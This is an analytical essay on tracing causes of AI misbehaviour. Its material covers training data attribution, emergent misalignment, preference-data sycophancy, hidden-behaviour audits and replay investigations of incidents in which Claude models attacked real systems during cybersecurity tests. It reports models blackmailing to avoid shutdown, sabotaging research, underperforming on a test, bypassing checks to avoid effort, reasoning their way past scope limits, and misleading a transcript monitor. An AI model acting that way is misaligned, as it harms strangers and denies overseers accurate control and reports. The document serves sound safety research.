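Anthropic had no telltale word to search for. In 2025 it had published tests in which models from several developers, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why the Claude 4 models did this:

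- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
- Training for other abilities had generalized badly.
- Safety training had left a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so when Claude acted as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Their best evidence against a bad reward is a test that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used a randomly chosen name. If safety training had rewarded the bad behavior, it should have been most common under the name "Claude", the character this training shaped. The result is weaker evidence about training for other abilities, because a habit learned in coding tasks need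 not depend on the name.

Kutasov and colleagues also put four versions of a smaller model through further reinforcement learning. Behavior kept improving, even in the version that had received no special preparation, and they took this as evidence against both of the other explanations. But the run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it could not have revealed a problem caused by training for other abilities.

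The rest of the evidence comes from attempts to fix the behavior. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra fine-tuning, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar transcripts that also discuss the ethical reasons | About 3% |
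| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to improve the answers | 19% |

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

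The model seems to have lacked good reasoning more than examples of agents in such situations, so these results fit poorly with the gap as Kutasov and colleagues describe it. Adding 10,000 of those examples reduced misbehavior by just seven points, far less than expected if their absence had been the only problem. The advice data nearly eliminated the misbehavior, even though it consisted of ordinary chats in which the user had the dilemma and no tools were involved.

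The gap is also hard to distinguish from a bad reward. When the researchers selected transcripts using Anthropic's reward model, the results were even worse than 15%. They think this model was bad at evaluating such situations. If so, the reward model and the safety data had the same gap, and adding agent scenarios to reinforcement learning without improving the reward model might have made matters worse.

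### What a cure proves

As with Jueng's grid, a successful cure doesn't show that its absence caused the original problem. In Anthropic's case, several different datasets each reduced the misbehavior. The absence of each one counts as a cause under the counterfactual definition, because adding that dataset would have changed the outcome. So does the absence of every other remedy that works, including those nobody has invented. Engineers need a standard for what safety training should have contained before they can call one absence the fault.

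Removing the suspected cause is more informative. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this to test whether models learn bad behavior from what people write about AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different versions of the same text and gave them questions with one acceptable and one harmful answer. They had written extra training documents about the situations in one set of questions but not the other.

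| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

In the first set of questions, removing the suspected cause reduced harmful choices by 14 points, while the cure reduced them by 36. Judging the cause's effect by the cure's would therefore have greatly overestimated it. The 14-point reduction can't be attributed only to removing stories of evil machines, because the filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI. After filtering, the model still chose the harmful answer 31% of the time, perhaps partly because pretraining text also contains many descriptions of people who lie and scheme to keep their jobs.

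Adding bad examples changed answers slightly on one set of questions and not at all on the other. After the same fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on the bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one. Discussion of AI in the training data therefore looks like a partial cause of these models' choices. Multiple-choice answers from small models are only weak evidence about blackmail by Claude.

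Another direct test is to measure the behavior in checkpoints saved throughout Claude 4's own training. A rate that was high after pretraining and fell later would be evidence for the gap, while a rate that rose during reinforcement learning would be evidence for a bad reward or bad generalization. Kutasov and colleagues don't report these measurements, but they describe training with and without a suspect environment as a simple way to test a hypothesis, and say such experiments are now part of their standard process.

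### Estimating the influence of an example

Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so nobody can repeat one for every document that might be responsible. Training data attribution instead estimates what would happen if an example were removed or given more weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Verbatim methods search the training data for text that matches the model's output, much as OpenAI searched for "goblin". Gradient-based methods estimate how an example changed the model's parameters, so they can identify influential examples that look nothing like the output.

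The standard gradient-based estimate is the influence function:

influence of example z on behavior φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here φ is a number that measures the behavior, such as how harmful the model's answers are, and moving the parameters in the direction ∇φ increases it. The loss ℓ(z) measures how badly the model predicts example z, and training on z moves the parameters in the direction −∇ℓ(z). The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises when the parameters move. Its inverse reduces the estimated effect in directions where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

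Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇φ is (2, 1), and H has 6 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Example A has the gradient (−3, 0), and example B has (0, −2). Without H, A would have an influence of 6 and B an influence of 2. But the rest of the data resists changes to the first parameter six times as strongly as changes to the second, so the full formula gives 1 for A and 2 for B.

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tried both in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in general. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to varied test questions were misaligned.

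The researchers checked their influence scores by filtering the data and retraining, 12 times for each filter. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores were therefore informative, but no small group of examples was responsible, and most of the misalignment remained even after the best filtering.

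The scores also depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different seeds, the scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. A list of harmful examples found with one model is therefore of limited use for another. The scores also don't show why an example matters, and the researchers found no convincing explanation. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these qualities worked less well than selecting it by score.

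A training example can resemble a behavior without causing it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that make models harmful when amplified. In one model, amplifying a single pattern made 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for those that activated such patterns most strongly and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This is some evidence against a simple version of the theory that models blackmail people because they were trained on stories about evil AI. However, fine-tuning on a document late in training may not have the same effect as including it in pretraining.

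### Retraining without the suspect data

The bad advice in Paulo and colleagues' experiment was deliberate, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a harmful behavior that nobody planted. The behavior arose in OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. DPO makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without using a separate reward model. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward, it often complied with such requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

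The method avoids gradients and compares patterns of internal activity:

1. The researchers take prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterward. They feed both responses to the earlier model, subtract its activity for the refusal from its activity for the harmful answer, and average the differences. The result is a vector, called a probe, that represents the change in behavior.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtract the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the accepted one.
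3. They rank the pairs by how closely these differences point in the same direction as the probe.

They then changed the data and repeated DPO. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the fault was in the labels, which serve as the reward in DPO.

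The 63% figure is the better estimate of how much those pairs contributed. Swapping the labels removes the harmful training signal but also adds 30,000 examples that teach the model to refuse, so the other figure includes both effects.

Once built, the probe costs about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judges each pair. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but the probe achieved the largest overall reduction in the harmful behavior. The OLMo 2 dataset also records which of 20 language models wrote each answer. Leaving out the data from the four worst models reduced the behavior by 84%.

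### A habit that no example contains

The same method failed on the next OLMo model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints had therefore already identified DPO as the responsible stage.

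Blank and colleagues could not find the examples responsible for the model's habit of wrongly giving in when users correct it. Only 11 conversations in the preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in during those. The habit remained after the researchers ranked the preference pairs with a probe and removed up to 60,000 of them.

The cause was which models had written the answers. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. The large model is better, but it is also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user who objects. DPO trained OLMo to resemble the large model more and the small one less, including in how often it gives in. Training on this half alone produced a rate of giving in of 35%. When the researchers swapped the accepted and rejected labels,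 the rate fell to 0.6%, well below its level before DPO. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted much of the variation in the result.

Checking the training examples one at a time would reveal no fault here, because each is acceptable by itself. The fault appears only when the diagnosis treats the two models that generated the data as a single component. Engineers could delete over 70% of the dataset without reducing the habit, since about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs are enough to teach it fully.

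Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder still, because the model generates its own training examples. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to use the nonsense word "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to answers that contained it. Several gradient-based methods found the rewarded answers at four to five times the chance rate. But ranking training steps by gradient size, using no information about the habit, worked about as well. The methods had mostly detected when the model was learning, not which answers had taught it the habit. When Nautiyal scored individual answers and controlled for their fluency, the conclusions changed from one training run to the next, and even between two samples from the same model.

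Retraining gave a clear result, unlike the scores. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same setup, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect. Nautiyal tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but the results suggest that OpenAI was wise to compare the scores of answers with and without goblins rather than rely on gradients.

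### Naming a behavior and finding its source

All these investigations started from a known behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an investigator can discover a hidden one. The researchers gave language models 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behavior in two ways, through example conversations and through documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, for a total of 56 models.

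The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a target model, uses any extra tools the researchers provide, and finishes with ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them matches the implanted behavior. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the network's internal activity helped less. Some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent, which used them too little or failed to turn the evidence into a good guess.

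How easily the agent found a behavior depended heavily on how it was implanted. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained with documents, but brought much smaller gains on models trained with conversations. However, the agent never has to say which kind of training a model received. If it recognizes flattery in two models, it scores the same for both, even though fixing one would mean removing documents from its training data and fixing the other would mean removing conversations.

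In the goblin case, by contrast, users could see the behavior without any tools, but OpenAI took months to find its source. A benchmark for tracing a behavior to its source would have to give the investigator the rewards, the training data and earlier checkpoints as well as the finished model.

### When a model's output trains its successor

Formal diagnosis normally assumes a fixed list of components that fail independently. Neither assumption held in the goblin inquiry, because a faulty reward in one model created a second fault in the next model's training data. Engineers can express this link in Reiter's logic, but only if they list the components separately for each model generation.

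This link can also make the most direct test misleading. Suppose engineers remove the Nerdy reward, retrain on data that still mentions goblins, and get a model that mentions them as often as before. They might conclude that the reward wasn't the cause, even though the habit began with it.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) provides a simple way to estimate how long such a habit lasts. It analyzes models that train repeatedly on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models, and assumes that each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data. If a share λ of the data is real and the current model wrote the rest, then

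hₜ₊₁ = λb + (1 − λ)hₜ

where hₜ is how often model t shows the habit and b is how often it occurs in real text. Say that goblins appear in 4% of the model's answers and 1% of real text, and that real text makes up a tenth of the data. After engineers remove the reward, the rate falls to 3.7% in the next model, and the excess takes seven generations to halve. With equal amounts of real and generated text, it halves every time. Any steady supply of real text eventually brings the habit back to its natural level, which agrees with the paper's conclusion that a relatively small amount stabilizes training. Without any, the habit never fades.

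Filtering is faster, but it requires something to filter for. The word "goblin" is easy to search for, but the sycophancy in OLMo 3 left no visible trace in the data. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a trait can pass between models even through unrelated text. In the original experiment, researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the same effect when a model told to love an animal only paraphrased other people's sentences. Training on the paraphrases raised a second model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it.

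How much this matters in commercial training is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, full training may not show it. But Blank and colleagues used a realistic training pipeline, and inspecting individual answers would not have revealed the problem there either. Developers can still record which model wrote each example. Goodfire could leave out the four worst sources only because the OLMo 2 dataset included that record.

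## Finding out why a language model misbehaved in one incident

A habit such as OpenAI's goblin metaphors appears in thousands of conversations, so engineers can compare how often it occurs under different conditions, but a serious incident may happen only once. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only meant to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them would be enough. But if the model meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

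The post calls the investigation of such cases "model forensics". It distinguishes misalignment, in which a model knowingly violated the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realizing it. To tell the two apart, investigators have to find out how the model understood its situation, which they can't measure directly.

### From written reasoning to experiments

*Model Incrimination* (2026) sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and list everything that might explain the behavior. They then test each explanation by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. These tests are needed because the written reasoning may omit or misstate what drives the model's actions. The paper applies the protocol in six environments where models acting as agents do something worrying.

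In a similar case, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with routine content, the rate fell to zero, so the surveillance material had triggered the warnings.

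Finding the motive took more experiments. Removing the ethical content from the review reduced the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when several motives were removed together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after other motives were gone, so an investigator who changed one thing at a time would have missed the country's effect.

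The model's decision to warn also depended on who the reader was. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. A model motivated only by ethics should have warned the regulator at least as often as the board, so the reader's financial stake also seems to matter. The model's own explanations would not have revealed this ranking of motives, because it endorsed many at once and ethics was not the one it cited most.

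### An exoneration and a partial incrimination

In another environment, DeepSeek R1 did worse than it could on a mathematics test after reading documentation about what would happen to a model that scored too well. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that R1 often read the documentation as an instruction to underperform, although the behavior looks like a deliberate attempt to avoid the consequences. The post suggests that reinforcement learning encourages such readings because the details in a training environment usually matter to the task. The remedy for this misunderstanding is to state the instructions clearly.

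The same post describes a case closer to incrimination. Developers ask Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contains many errors, which block the change until someone fixes them. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround that violated its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

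The investigators tested a prediction from each explanation. If the model was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, and it did, with the rate falling smoothly as errors decreased. If it had mistakenly concluded that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. Together, these results show that the model took the shortcut deliberately.

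It is less clear whether the model knew that the developers would object. A model that knew might try to hide the workaround, so the investigators let it choose between a narrow later review that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would catch it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. This doesn't show that it was unaware, because it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to hide it. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

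Some conclusions that a model did not misbehave deliberately are also open to doubt. Kimi K2 Thinking often copied answers from a validation set into a prompt it was supposed to improve. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The post interprets this as evidence that the copying came from poor judgment rather than deliberate cheating. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to record it.

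Investigators have no known correct answer to check their explanation of an incident against, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. The more independent the experiments are, the stronger the evidence from their agreement. Reading a model's reasoning and asking it follow-up questions both rely on the model's account of itself, so both can lead to the same error. A change in behavior after an edit to the environment is better corroboration. Such experiments require the full message history and a copy of the files. Investigators can't restore a live website to its earlier state, so they usually have another language model simulate the website's replies.

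### Evaluations connected to the internet by mistake

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. At the time, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently mistaken the real targets for part of a simulation.

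In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised this account. It added a fourth incident, which Anthropic had found in August among transcripts that its first scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. The assessment also identified two faults in the models themselves, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies their actions) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude said.

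The environment did not meet its own specification, and one observation, the statement about internet access, was false. The two accounts differ over whether the policy was also at fault. Anthropic thinks an isolated environment would have prevented the incidents, but this doesn't rule out a fault in the policy, because a more careful model would have prevented them too.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all scanners that security companies use to inspect new packages. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

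### Testing observation against policy

Anthropic's researchers checked whether Mythos 5 had received enough evidence to recognize that it was acting on a real system. They showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly drew that conclusion in three cases, about 1% of its actions. In its reasoning, it treated 72% of the results as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

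This points to the policy, since the same model could interpret most of the observations correctly. But the comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies answered a direct question about each result while the original model was working on a task. The copies also had not read the false statement about internet access, which even an unbiased reader would have given some weight. Giving the copies the original prompt along with each result would show how much of the gap comes from that statement.

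The researchers then used counterfactual replay. They returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added technical signs that the system was real, and let the model continue. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, as the July account suggested, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

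A model can write that a target may be real and still think it probably isn't, so the researchers also added a line to a tool's output stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. With this line added, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

If the model only has to avoid targets it has been told are real, this last result suggests that the false observation caused the incident and the policy was not at fault. Anthropic's stricter standard, which seems right, requires the model to hold back whenever there is a serious chance of harming a stranger, and by that standard its policy was faulty. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5% and went ahead. When the questioner asked why, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%.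 When the researchers challenged such admissions in general, the model withdrew them in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Another test used a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action:

| Turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
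|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder gives the same information wherever it appears, so a lack of information can't explain the decline. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started it. The edit itself may also contribute, because when the reminder is three turns back, the model reads a transcript in which it has apparently ignored the instruction for three turns. Aditya and Gerson found that DeepSeek R1 deceived people in one environment to stay consistent with earlier behavior the researchers had written for it, though the other models they studied did not.

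### How far to trust the model's account

Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript of the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

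The model's answers also depended on the wording and setting of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. At least some of its answers therefore did not accurately report what was guiding its actions.

Anthropic looked for better evidence inside the network. One tool turns the network's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the description suggested that something was real, although the model's nearby text expressed no doubt. But the descriptions can contain made-up details. They can also be ambiguous. Some described the model's answers as building a justification, which may mean only that the model was writing an argument. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

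Written reasoning also misled an automatic monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the chain of thought, and about 50% when researchers left only the actions and their results. Investigators can make the same mistake if they take a model's description of its situation as fact. Researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and follow-up answers than replays or internal measurements, so Anthropic still trusts the written evidence more. That ranking is questionable when a model is suspected of biased reasoning, and the replays of Mythos 5 gave clearer results.

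### Similar attacks with different causes

The other incidents had the same kind of symptom, but the replays point to different faults. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognized the company was real and assumed the organizers had included it in the exercise. An unreleased research model lost access to its target, tested whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model later recognized a real company and stopped.

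| Model | Change with little effect | Change with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old: attacks or other contact with its systems went from 69% to 67% | A notice forbidding access: contact fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Research model | Neutral words added to its reasoning: it stopped in 14% of replays instead of 5.5% | Words stating that the company was real: it stopped in every replay |

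Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it was permitted to do, and a direct note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely. More evidence that the company was real could not help, because the model had already recognized that it was.

When the researchers supplied the conclusion that the company was real, the research model always acted on it correctly, so the fault in its policy was mostly a failure to reach that conclusion, not a failure to act on it. Mythos 5 seems to have had both faults, because it misread the evidence and also carried on when it admitted that the target might be real. The research model did stop in the original run, but this was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of unedited replays from the same point.

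Having no way to end the task also contributed. When the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but an error in the testing software kept the task running. The model then broke into another organization's system. Adding a way to stop would be an easy repair to the environment, but it would not make the policy better at judging evidence.

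### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had consistently rewarded biased reasoning. In the most common form, the model recognized that it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests would not detect it.

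The closest match to the incident appeared in about 0.025% of training episodes, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because of a flaw. The model was right that those tasks were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may incline a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

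The falling rates do not rule this out. A model could learn the assumption from thousands of harmless episodes that no classifier would flag, because the assumption was correct in all of them. It would then be like the robot that found the coffee cup by looking for the bowl. Developers could test this by training one copy of a model with some tasks connected to real systems under close control and another copy only in simulations, then comparing their judgments.

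Anthropic has better evidence about training that the model lacked. It had prepared a few alignment environments, in which the task is impossible and the model earns its reward only by accepting failure. Employees tried one version of Mythos 5 trained with these environments and one trained without them. They found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake.

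In a later experiment, researchers started from a checkpoint halfway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training with a broader set of alignment environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new version. This is good evidence that such environments reduce biased reasoning. But as with Anthropic's remedies for blackmail, reducing the behavior doesn't show what caused it.

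The original choice between two versions is even harder to interpret because the released version was also trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned to ask fewer questions may also check less often whether a target is in scope. Anthropic does not report testing the penalty separately.

Another suspected cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do this, then gave it a simulated exercise based on an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out against the company Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, which shows that learning to exploit flawed tasks can lead to such attacks. But eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never attacked in the same exercise, so the experiment doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than the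 others elsewhere.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident in July. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these 10 runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

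Unlike Anthropic's partner, the institute had connected the models to the internet on purpose and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised by the attacks under those conditions. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. Both objections concern the test environment and don't explain why some models attacked far more often than others under the same conditions.

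UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces its inquiry into the models' part in the incident. The full study is by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. It relies on compaction, a routine step in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. The experiment ran as follows:

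1. The researchers compacted the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was simulated, with neutral ones.
2. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether attacking would harm a real person.

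With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasize those three, and any such case is worrying, but the added section also reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%. In both inquiries, evidence that the target was real changed what the model said far more than what it did, while an explicit statement or prohibition changed its actions.

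Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

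The neutral wording in step 1 helps locate the fault. In the original run, the summary called real people personas, and the model read that description as fact on every later turn, so part of the policy's output had become part of its observation. The attacks continued after the researchers removed the misleading words, so the words were not needed to sustain the attacks, although they may have helped start them.

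### Motivated reasoning or confusion

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that a fair exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the target had to be part of the exercise. This reasoning holds only if the attack was the intended solution.

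The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task.

This explanation is plausible, but the one-sided arguments are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A model that had concluded out of confusion that the maintainer was simulated would also give bad arguments for that conclusion and none against it. Reversing the incentive would separate the two explanations. The model could be given a task that it could complete only if a certain person was real, such as collecting opinions from real users. The goal would be shaping its reasoning if it then interpreted the same file as a sign of a human programmer,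 whereas the fault would be a fixed assumption if it still concluded that the person was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favors models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they lacked the training records to test this. Anthropic had the records, and the rates it measured did not rise during reinforcement learning. That counts against the simplest version of the idea, but it is little evidence for or against a version in which training rewards the convenient conclusion without the model writing a recognizable excuse.

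### Why newer models attacked less

UK AISI and Anthropic also built simulated exercises that start at or near the beginning, so the model doesn't pick up partway through a long attack. Mythos 5 did worst in both. Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, while UK AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

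| Model | UK AISI: delivered malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two October reports differ on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

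Comparing runs with and without such remarks can help. Aditya and Gerson did this for the funding email and found nearly identical behavior in both groups. But the comparison requires a sufficient number of attacks, and Mythos 5.1 made hardly any in UK AISI's exercise. A low attack rate can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but when it stopped short of doing so, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier.

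The two organizations agree about Mythos 5, which is reassuring, but their findings are not fully independent. They shared their findings during the inquiry, and both replayed edited transcripts and used Claude models to grade the results. METR, an outside evaluation organization, is to review both sets of incidents.

### What an edited transcript changes

A replay is supposed to change one thing, but a small edit to a long transcript can have side effects. The summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK" still described the attack the model had been preparing, and Mythos 5's reasoning included a comment on the contradiction. The three replays in which it continued may therefore partly reflect how it handles a contradictory document. Developers would normally put an order not to attack in the prompt, where it might influence a model more.

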